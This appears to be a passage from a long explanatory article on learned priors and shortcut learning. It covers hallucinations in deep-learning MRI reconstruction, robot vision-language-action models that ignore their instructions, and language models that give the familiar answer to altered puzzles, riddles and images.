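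Clinicians have since tested commercial versions on patients. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* (2025) used Deep Resolve Boost, from Siemens Healthineers, to cut one scan from 3 minutes 51 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (2025) covered 33 patients within two days of brain tumour surgery, when doctors want to know whether any tumour remains. *Insights into Accelerated MRI Protocols for Pediatric Brain Assessment in Emergency Cases* (2026) includes a six-year-old with a traumatic brain injury. A learned prior is least reliable for patients like those in the last two studies, whose brains differ from a typical one.

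*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites another group's comparison of accelerated Deep Resolve Boost scans with standard ones. Image quality was as good or better in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there. The comparison changed the scan and the software together, so some of the artefacts may come from data missing from the accelerated scans rather than from the software. These errors also made normal tissue look abnormal, which is the opposite of what returning a typical example would do.

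### When a prior is safe

Doing without a prior is not a realistic option for these scans. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, describe the usual approach as choosing the image that minimises a sum of two terms. In the notation used above, it is

$$\|H\theta - g\|^2 + \lambda R(\theta)$$

The first term measures disagreement with the measurement. The second is the prior, which is large for unrealistic images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, a compromise like the one in the worked example with noise. Without the second term, all images that differ only in their null component score the same. Setting that component to zero avoids hallucinations by Bhadra and colleagues' definition, but it can leave artefacts throughout the image. Reconstruction from a complete scan would rely less on a prior, but the scan would take longer, and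 Heckel and colleagues note that long scans are hard on patients and give them more time to move, which spoils the image. Muckley and colleagues cite a study in which learned reconstructions of knee scans from a quarter of the data were clinically interchangeable with ordinary ones. However, several of Muckley and colleagues' own radiologists would not have accepted any of the brain images reconstructed from an eighth of the data.

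The danger depends on $D$, the greatest distance between two realistic images that both fit a measurement. Any image a method returns is at least $D/2$ away from one of those two, so no method can guarantee a smaller error. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that if a method's output is realistic and fits the measurement, its error is at most $D$. A prior is therefore safe when $D$ is smaller than any detail that would change a decision. When $D$ is larger, the remedy is to measure more, because a better network cannot help.

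They illustrate this with handwritten digits shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained networks to restore the digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same picture, so each small picture had only one correct restoration, and the gap in the training data did no harm. With noise, different digits could fit the same small picture, and the networks began to hallucinate, in one case restoring a 4 as a 9. They hallucinated more often as the noise increased.

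Iagaru and colleagues estimate $D$ for a real scan by searching a collection for the two most different images that fit the measurement. If a doctor would treat the two differently, the scan is not enough to decide the diagnosis. Searching a finite collection can underestimate $D$ but never overestimate it. The underestimate is worst when the collection is uniform, because a collection of healthy brains, for example, contains no pair that differs by a tumour. For the fastMRI scans, the search rarely finds any stored image that fits.

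In their other test, a radiologist who suspects that the software has removed a cyst copies one from another scan, keeps only its null component (the part the scanner cannot measure) and blends that into the reconstruction. The altered image fits the measurement about as well as the original did. If it still looks like a real scan with a cyst, the radiologist cannot rule out a cyst from the measurement alone. The test requires a linear model of the scanner, and it checks only the details that someone thinks to try.

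## Robots that ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction as input and produce the movements of a robot arm. The image shows what the robot could do in a scene, and the instruction specifies which of those things it should do. If each scene in the training data goes with only one task, a model can choose its movements from the image alone. Many models trained on such data carry out the task they learned for a scene, whatever instruction they receive.

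Engineers usually build these models from a vision-language model already trained on large collections of pictures and text. They often attach an action expert, a second network that generates smooth movements, and train the combination on recorded demonstrations. At each step, the model receives the current camera images and the instruction, and outputs a short stretch of movement. Training reduces the difference between this movement and the demonstrated one. A demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so language is the least varied part of the data.

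### The spoon and the Coke can

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three of these models in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The models had trained on both tasks, but the spoon task came from one collection of demonstrations, Bridge, and the Coke task only from another, RT-1.

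Both collections belong to Open X-Embodiment, a set of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its collections. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one collection, and most collections had fewer than ten tasks. They also compared the opening pictures within each collection. Even DROID, a recent collection designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less varied than standard sets of photographs. Laboratories rarely move their cameras or change their rooms between recordings, so a picture is usually enough to identify its collection and therefore the few tasks that are likely.

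### How merging collections ties viewpoint to task

Xing and colleagues analyse this using two collections of equal size. Let $u$ be the factors that matter to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ the irrelevant factors, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each collection, $u$ and $v$ are independent, and the two collections share no values of either.

After merging, the entropy of $u$ in bits is

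$$H(u) = \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2} + 1$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values in the two collections. The extra bit records which collection an example came from, and the same formula holds for $v$. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit, because the viewpoint reveals the collection and nothing else about the task. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives the normalised mutual information:

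$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the collections, $H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$.

If each collection contains one task filmed from one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each collection instead has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so $C$ is 12 and the result is 0.25. The viewpoint still narrows the 16 possible tasks to eight, but a model needs the instruction to choose among them.

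The shortcut can be strong even when the value is low, because $C$ adds the variety of tasks to the variety of viewpoints. Two collections with one task and 64 viewpoints each also have $C = 12$ and a value of 0.25, yet every viewpoint determines the task. The instruction can add up to 3 bits in the earlier example but nothing in this one, by the general limit on what a second input can add.

Xing and colleagues also give a bound for collections that overlap. Let $S$ be the share of each collection's examples whose tasks also occur in the other collection, plus the same shares for viewpoints, so that $S$ runs from 0 to 4. The normalised mutual information is then at most

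$$\frac{4-S}{C+4-S}$$

With $C = 12$ and half of the tasks and viewpoints shared, $S$ is 2 and the bound is 0.14. With complete overlap, the bound is zero.

The proof, however, holds only if the shared values are equally common in both collections. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses task A and viewpoint A 90% of the time each, and the second uses task B and viewpoint B 90% of the time each. The overlap is complete, so the bound is zero, yet 82% of the merged examples still pair task A with viewpoint A or task B with viewpoint B. Overlap helps, but a few shared examples do not remove a correlation that is strong in the rest of the data.

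The distance between collections may also matter. In a linear model, moving the two sets of viewpoints twice as far apart roughly doubles the first training update to the weight on viewpoint. In Open X-Embodiment, pictures from different collections lie far apart, while the instructions are similar because most describe picking up, placing, opening and closing. Viewpoint is therefore the more available feature, in Hermann and colleagues' sense of the word.

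### Building the shortcut and breaking it

Xing and colleagues then deliberately created the shortcut in LIBERO, a widely used simulator of a robot arm at a table. Every task was to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's starting place varied and the instruction named it. One set of training data paired some starting places with one range of viewpoints, and a second set paired other places with another range. The researchers then tested the robot with these pairings swapped.

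The models never succeeded on the swapped pairings when the viewpoints within each range were too alike or the two ranges were too far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised success above zero. This held for $\pi_0$, a large model already trained on many robots, for the smaller MiniVLA, and for a purely visual model. Adding more bowl positions to each collection helped the two models that receive instructions but did not help the visual one. The models stopped performing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one well, so a success rate can stay at zero while the shortcut is weakening.

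In one case, more variety made performance worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. The change had split two collections into ten smaller ones, each completely uniform.

They repeated the experiment with a real arm and two cameras. They trained $\pi_0$ on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. With the cameras swapped, the model succeeded in 20% of trials. People who watched the recordings scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none, and the average score was 0.6.

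Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. The new recordings never showed either bag from its missing side, so the model did not learn the swapped pairings directly from them. Using software to generate each original recording from the other camera's viewpoint gave 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15. Each condition had only ten trials, so the improvement over the original 20% success rate is more certain than the ranking of the two remedies.

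### High scores on familiar tasks

LIBERO is also the most common benchmark for these models, and several score above 95% on it. In October 2025, two groups published harder versions, which show that a high score on the original is weak evidence of general ability.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a model can pass by repeating a movement from training. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects or asked for a different task in a familiar scene, the success rates of two leading models, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, fell from over 90% to zero.

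Individual trials suggest that the robot was repeating memorised movements. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers took the bottle away, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the movement. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on failed when told to do both in one instruction.

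Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing seven factors one at a time. The score of $\pi_0$ fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when they moved the main camera and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Rewriting the instructions in longer or more indirect words lowered scores much less, by an average of 25 percentage points across the ten models, the second-smallest drop of the seven.

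This could mean that the models can interpret many wordings or that they hardly use the instructions. To find out which, Fei and colleagues changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. These results fit the second explanation much better.

The models do depend on their cameras, since success was also near zero when every image was black. They performed fairly well with extra objects on the table but poorly when the target had moved. They seem to use the image to recognise a scene and select a movement learned for it, much as the retrieval method in 3D reconstruction recognised a chair and returned a stored shape. The movement is close to a template, although it still responds to small changes.

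### "Do something"

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every instruction in the LIBERO benchmark with a phrase such as "do something". A trial still counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task, which the instruction no longer named. The table gives success rates in per cent for LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. $\pi_{0.5}$ is a newer version of $\pi_0$, trained on more varied data.

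| Model and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, original instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| $\pi_0$, "do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, original instruction | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, "do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |

The suites differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. In the Object suite, the set of objects on the table changes with the task, so a model can infer the target from the scene. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene with the same objects. A robot that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is about what $\pi_{0.5}$ achieved without the original instructions. With them, it succeeded 97.2% of the time, so the model does use language when the scene doesn't identify the task.

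Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, measured how predictable the instructions are by training a classifier to name the instruction from a single frame of a demonstration. For the Object suite, the remaining entropy was $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, which is practically zero. A classifier that had memorised its frames would also give a tiny value, so the exact figure matters little. The entropy was 0.072 for their own set of tasks, which had 75 instructions and randomly placed objects.

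Even this second figure is small, since seventy-five equally likely instructions would have an entropy of about 6 bits if the picture revealed nothing about them. It may be small partly because most frames come from the middle of a demonstration, when the arm is already moving towards its target. The instruction is therefore essential only at the start, and a training loss averaged over all frames gives those first moments little weight.

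One result from Fei and colleagues does not fit the table. They gave OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction and reported a large drop in success only in the Long suite, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. In the Goal suite, a model without instructions cannot know which of the ten goals the test expects, so it is hard to see how it could have avoided a large drop there too. The results for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ are more consistent with how the suites are built.

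### A fix that raises success without an instruction

Zhan and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first trains the model on many paraphrases of each instruction. The second runs the model twice, with the instruction $l$ and with none, and exaggerates the difference. For an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new score is

$$s(a|o,\emptyset) + \gamma\,[\,s(a|o,l) - s(a|o,\emptyset)\,]$$

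where $\emptyset$ means no instruction and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The first term is the visual prior, which reflects what the model would do from the picture alone. The bracket isolates the effect of the words.

With this second part alone, success under a blank instruction rose from 25% to 63% for $\pi_0$ and from 50% to 71% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Zhan and colleagues present such gains as resilience, but the formula suggests another reading, because the exaggeration cannot have caused them. When the instruction is blank, the two terms in the bracket are equal and cancel, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Consistent with this, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored between 69% and 71% on blank instructions in their tests at every setting of $\gamma$ from 1.05 to 3.

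The gain must come from the changed training, which probably included practice without instructions so that the model could supply the visual prior. Such practice would make a model better at guessing the usual task from the scene. A correct guess counts as a success, but a person who had typed nothing might prefer the robot to stay still. Zhan and colleagues expect their model to hesitate when an instruction is as vague as "do something", but with that phrase the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 47% to 69%. It stayed at about 10% in the Goal suite, where guessing does not help.

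The same suite provides better evidence that using both parts of the remedy also helps with language. When the researchers hid each word with a probability of 60%, the full remedy raised $\pi_0$'s success rate on Goal tasks from 10% to 51% and $\pi_{0.5}$'s from 43% to 51%. The picture could not have supplied the goal, so the models must have made better use of the remaining words.

### More varied demonstrations

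Changing the data is the most direct remedy. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated recordings with varied scenes. Its overall score on their benchmark rose from about 68% to about 80%. The score rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a changed starting pose. The training and the test varied the same kinds of conditions, so these gains are weak evidence of how the model would handle other kinds.

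Xing and colleagues also tried cutting objects out of recorded images and pasting them into other scenes. This made $\pi_0$ less likely to perform the wrong task, both in simulation and on the real arm. They have not tested any of their augmentations on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and the flaws in generated images would matter more.

Narrow training can make a model fail at new tasks even if its earlier training was broad. $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from a wide range of robot and other data before engineers adapted it to LIBERO, but it almost never completes a new task in a familiar LIBERO scene.

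### Separating the picture from the words

Other methods keep the demonstrations and change how the model learns from them. In their 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the model into two factors:

$$\pi(a|v,l) \propto \pi^p(a|v)\; L(l|v,a)$$

The first factor is a prior over actions $a$ given only the picture $v$. The second is the likelihood of the instruction $l$ given the picture and a proposed action. Suppose a scene contains a cup and a plate, and the prior probability of reaching for each is one half. If the instruction is nine times as likely given a reach for the cup as given a reach for the plate, the robot reaches for the cup with probability 0.9.

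The researchers first train the prior without any instructions, then freeze it while they train added layers that receive the words. The prior is meant to learn the visual shortcut in the first stage. In the second, only the words provide new information, which encourages the added layers to use them. But the instructions are still just as predictable from the pictures, so using the words can improve the model's fit to the training data only very slightly. On new tasks in the Object suite, this model succeeded 10% of the time, against 1% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of variety in LIBERO's instructions.

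A year later, the same team applied the idea to larger models in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the action expert is a weak point because it starts from random weights. It quickly learns to rely on the picture, and the corrections passed back from it then damage the attached vision-language model's ability to handle language. They therefore train the action expert on pictures and movements first, with the vision-language model frozen, then add layers for language and train everything together.

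The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on two LIBERO-PRO tests. One swaps the positions of objects, and the other gives the model an instruction for a new task in a familiar scene. LangForce, a method by Lian and colleagues, rewards a model for movements that depend on the instruction.

| Model | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 21 | 0.75 |
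| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| Action expert trained first | 27 | 28 |
| Reasoning model trained in simulation | 57.5 | 57.4 |

LangForce did much better than $\pi_{0.5}$ on new tasks but worse when objects had moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that forcing a model to depend on words makes it respond less to the picture. Training the action expert first improved both scores, but the gains were uneven, with 62% on new tasks in the Spatial suite and 12% in the Long suite.

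### Reasoning models that control a robot

The last row of the table comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues' *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026). They started from Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation instead of having it imitate demonstrations. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. At each step, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and gives the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

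Its success on standard LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6% through the same interface at its highest reasoning setting. $\pi_{0.5}$ is still far ahead on the standard test, with 96.9%, and it also did better when the researchers reworded instructions or changed how objects looked. It lost its lead only when the task required a different movement from the one it had learned. The model that is worst at instructions requiring a new movement would therefore rank first by standard score.

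Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning, as opposed to imitation, may explain the difference. Their model did lose most of its ability at the low reasoning setting, falling to 21.9% on standard LIBERO. But the two models also differ in size, control method and starting knowledge, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Starting knowledge may matter a great deal, because a general model can already interpret instructions, and if its first successes come from following them, the reward strengthens that habit.

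The model also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never trained on, while the original Qwen model completed none. These trials are better evidence that the model's movement skills transfer than that it follows instructions. They repeated two kinds of task from the simulator, picking up an object and lining up blocks, and gave the model no familiar alternative to the task requested.

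Speed is an obstacle, because one round of reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip, and occasionally more than half a minute. Harder tasks succeeded only when the prompt described the robot and the task in detail.

The model still fails at about four in ten new tasks in familiar scenes. A success rate does not distinguish fumbling the right object from fetching the wrong one, and the second error could be far more dangerous around people. Xing and colleagues' scoring for their real arm separates the two, but most benchmarks report only success. It is also unclear whether longer training would bring the shortcut back. LIBERO's scenes predict its tasks just as well under reinforcement learning as under imitation, so a model that stopped using the instructions could still earn almost the full reward in the suites where the image is enough to identify the task.

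## Language models that answer the familiar version of a question

The robot models trained on scenes that each came with very few tasks. The largest language models train on much of the public internet, but even data this varied can be almost uniform on one subject. Nearly every text about a famous riddle gives the same answer, and nearly every picture of a dog shows it with four legs. When researchers change the riddle or add a leg to the dog, models often give the answer that fits the familiar version.

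### Uniform answers inside varied data

Suppose a model has to state how many legs an animal has. Half of its training pictures show birds and half show dogs, and the usual number is right for 999 of every 1,000 animals of each kind. The answers have an entropy of about 1 bit, but once the model has recognised the animal, only 0.011 bits per picture remain. Counting the legs can therefore reduce its average log loss by at most 0.011 bits.

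This pairing is uniform, like that of cows with grass. When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on only one task, the training likewise favoured ignoring the prompts.

Unlike those small transformers, large models also train on pictures of coins, apples and crowds, where a model can't get the number just by recognising the subject, so their training favours learning to count. A wrong answer about a five-legged dog could mean that the model didn't count or that it miscounted, and a useful test has to distinguish the two.

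### Altered logos and five-legged animals

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built 1,392 test images around seven kinds of subject and showed them to five leading vision-language models of the time: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the test images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version of the subject.

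| Subject | What the researchers changed | Accuracy (%) | Familiar answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | added a leg to a bird or mammal | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | changed a stripe, circle or similar element | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| National flags | added or removed a star or stripe | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | removed or replaced one piece | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | added or removed a row or column | 2.26 | 93.45 |
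| Optical illusions | reversed the right answer in half of the images | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | made one cell break the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The questions about illusions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%. Without them, the average for the other six subjects is 11.4%.

The perfect scores on unaltered images are weak evidence that the models can count, because a model that knows a Go board has 19 lines each way can answer without counting them. The lines on an altered Go board are tedious to count, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with familiarity. Counting three legs is easy, so the failures on three-legged birds are stronger evidence that the models rely on the familiar answer.

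The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the grids had no familiar answer. In a typical grid, the number of dots in each cell followed a pattern that one cell broke. When asked about that cell, the models often gave the number that fit the pattern. A pattern within a single picture can therefore mislead a model much as one learned from its training data can.

Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. The background is a spurious feature here, because a car around a badge helps a model recognise the brand but does not affect the number of rings. For flags, boards and other drawn images, though, the researchers sometimes changed the design so much that the subject became harder to recognise. The gain is therefore better evidence about the effect of recognition in general than about the effect of backgrounds alone.

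Vo and colleagues sorted the answers of several reasoning models by how much text the model wrote before answering. As the length increased, accuracy rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell, while familiar answers kept getting rarer. The researchers did not control the length, and a model may write most about the pictures that are hardest for it, so longer reasoning may not have caused the later fall in accuracy.

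Another of their experiments shows more directly that a model can stop giving the familiar answer and still count incorrectly. They gave two models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini's share of familiar answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%.

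### A test with small numbers

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed a test to reduce this ambiguity, using 554 pairs of realistic pictures covering 379 subjects. One picture in each pair was normal and the other had an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the counts were small, and people checked every pair. The models chose from four answers.

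Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. If the models had miscounted and picked one of the three wrong options at random, the usual number would have made up about a third of the errors.

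A high score on normal pictures did not predict a high score on altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best accuracy on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. All the models in this comparison ran with extended reasoning switched off.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the researchers had removed something, such as one of a dog's legs, the models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when they had added something. Difficulty in counting also contributed. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall in this way on normal pictures, presumably because a model that recognises a spider can answer "eight" without counting.

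Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. That gain is much smaller than the one Vo and colleagues got by removing backgrounds, but an unblurred leg or wing still reveals a lot about the animal.

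The effect of model size varies between model families. In CounterCount, the larger models in a family generally did better, except in the Gemma 3 family. But Vo and colleagues found that in two families of open models, the larger versions gave the familiar answer more often.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model might miss a fifth leg because its vision component does not detect it. Vo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model in which an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers and a language model writes the answer from them. They froze the model and, at each of three points inside it, trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers at that point.

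| Where the answer came from | Accuracy on animals (%) | Accuracy on rectangles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model's own answer | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, even though a probe on its last layer could still distinguish them from four-legged ones. Guessing would score 50%. The model did somewhat better at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer.

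The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could easily have used it. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of labelled pictures for this one distinction, whereas the model had to answer an ordinary question. An image generator also added the fifth legs, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing. The model's weak score on rectangles suggests that it was poor at counting anyway. The model's language component has only half a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

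Alzahrani and colleagues looked for similar evidence in larger models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a computation. Attention to the parts that had to be counted was 35.2% higher when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 19.6% higher for Gemma-3-4B. These are correlations, and easier pictures might have produced both the extra attention and the right answers.

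The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. A model computes a score for each piece of the picture and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Adding $\log \alpha$ to the scores of the relevant pieces changes their combined share from $w$ to

$$\frac{\alpha w}{\alpha w + 1 - w}$$

If the legs had a tenth of the attention, an $\alpha$ of 3 would raise their share to a quarter. No new information enters the model, so any improvement must come from information it already had.

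Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. This supports the claim that models underuse the information they have, but the gain is small beside the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. The gain is also optimistic, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. Too little attention to the right place seems to be a minor cause of the gap. The probe is stronger evidence that the information is present in the model, but it was run on only one small model.

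### Altered puzzles

Text is a cleaner test than images in one respect, because a model receives every word exactly, whereas it can miss a shadowed leg in a picture. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected simple Chinese puzzles and changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one familiar problem, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version they "travel in the opposite directions", so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 got this altered problem wrong in both Chinese and English.

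Of the models tested on 158 pairs of original and altered text puzzles, o1 did best on the altered versions, scoring 29.87%, compared with 86.08% on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.46% to 22.66%. Models did worst on altered puzzles that had no solution, where o1 scored 13.75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.13%.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial and called the results "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must reach zero together, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The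 starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and turn maroon. Given this version, o1 still went through the old argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon group, and concluded that "they can all turn Maroon". The answer is right, but the reasoning doesn't prove it, because an outcome that this argument doesn't rule out could still be impossible.

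Scoring only the final answer can miss some recitation. Malek and colleagues read the models' solutions and found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 answers, and six of those 38 still reached the correct final answer. They found such material in 76 of GPT-4o's answers.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were close to perfect on the originals, but o3 scored 59.73% on the variants and GPT-4o scored 29.53%. Not all of the variants are trivial. In one, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the variant is set on a hot day. A multiple-choice form of the puzzle offers the alternative that the dog is bald, and failing to think of that is only a minor lapse in reasoning.

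In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. One original asks what the end of Christmas is, and the answer is the letter s. The altered version asks when the end of Christmas is, and the answer is 25 December. Nine models answered an average of 84.9% of the original riddles correctly, and 50.7% of the altered ones. Of their errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the question as if it still had a trick.

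The next table lists the model that did best on the altered puzzles in each test. The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the rows do not show progress over time.

| Test | Altered puzzles | Best model | Originals (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, the Chinese puzzles | 158 | o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 |
| Unpuzzles | 97 | o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Phantom Recall | 149 | o3 | nearly 100 | 59.7 |
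| Riddles without the trick | 30 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

### Is it memory?

Two experiments link these errors to memorised text. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic, so that the chameleons became fans of three football clubs. The new setting should not help a model that fails only because it can't solve the problem. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten unpuzzles, averaging 62%, compared with 52% on the unpuzzles before rewriting. They averaged 68% on the original puzzles.

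The new wording therefore recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. The models still did not come close to 100%, even though the problems were easy, so they also made errors that had nothing to do with the famous version. The researchers used o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to draft the new versions, and some of the gain may come from clearer wording.

Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model had memorised each original riddle by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking for the rest. For each standard step up in recall, the odds of a right answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning would not produce opposite effects on two such similar questions.

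But a model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, the highest rate in the study. On the altered riddles, Claude scored 34.6% and Gemini 86.0%. The study does not explain the difference, which may come from how the two companies trained their models after the initial stage of learning from text.

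### Typing errors and reasonable guesses

A model that answers "2.3 hours" to the altered question about the cars may have assumed that the user made a mistake, which can be a sensible assumption. Suppose that, of 10,000 people who ask about the two cars, 20 type the wrong direction by accident and 5 really mean that the cars drive apart. A model that assumes a mistake whenever it sees the unusual wording will then be right four times in five.

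Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were correct as written and that they should follow the literal wording. The average gap between scores on the original and altered puzzles narrowed only from 51.96 to 46.90 points. Some models improved more. The score of o1 on the altered puzzles rose from 29.87% to 41.01%. But the instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 81.90% to 44.43%. The researchers noticed that models had become too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

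Some of the wrong answers probably come from models treating the change as a typing error, but most probably do not. The explanation fits best where the altered question makes little sense, such as one about how long two cars driving apart will take to meet. It fits the pictures less well, because a typing error would not add a leg to a dog. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, but average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

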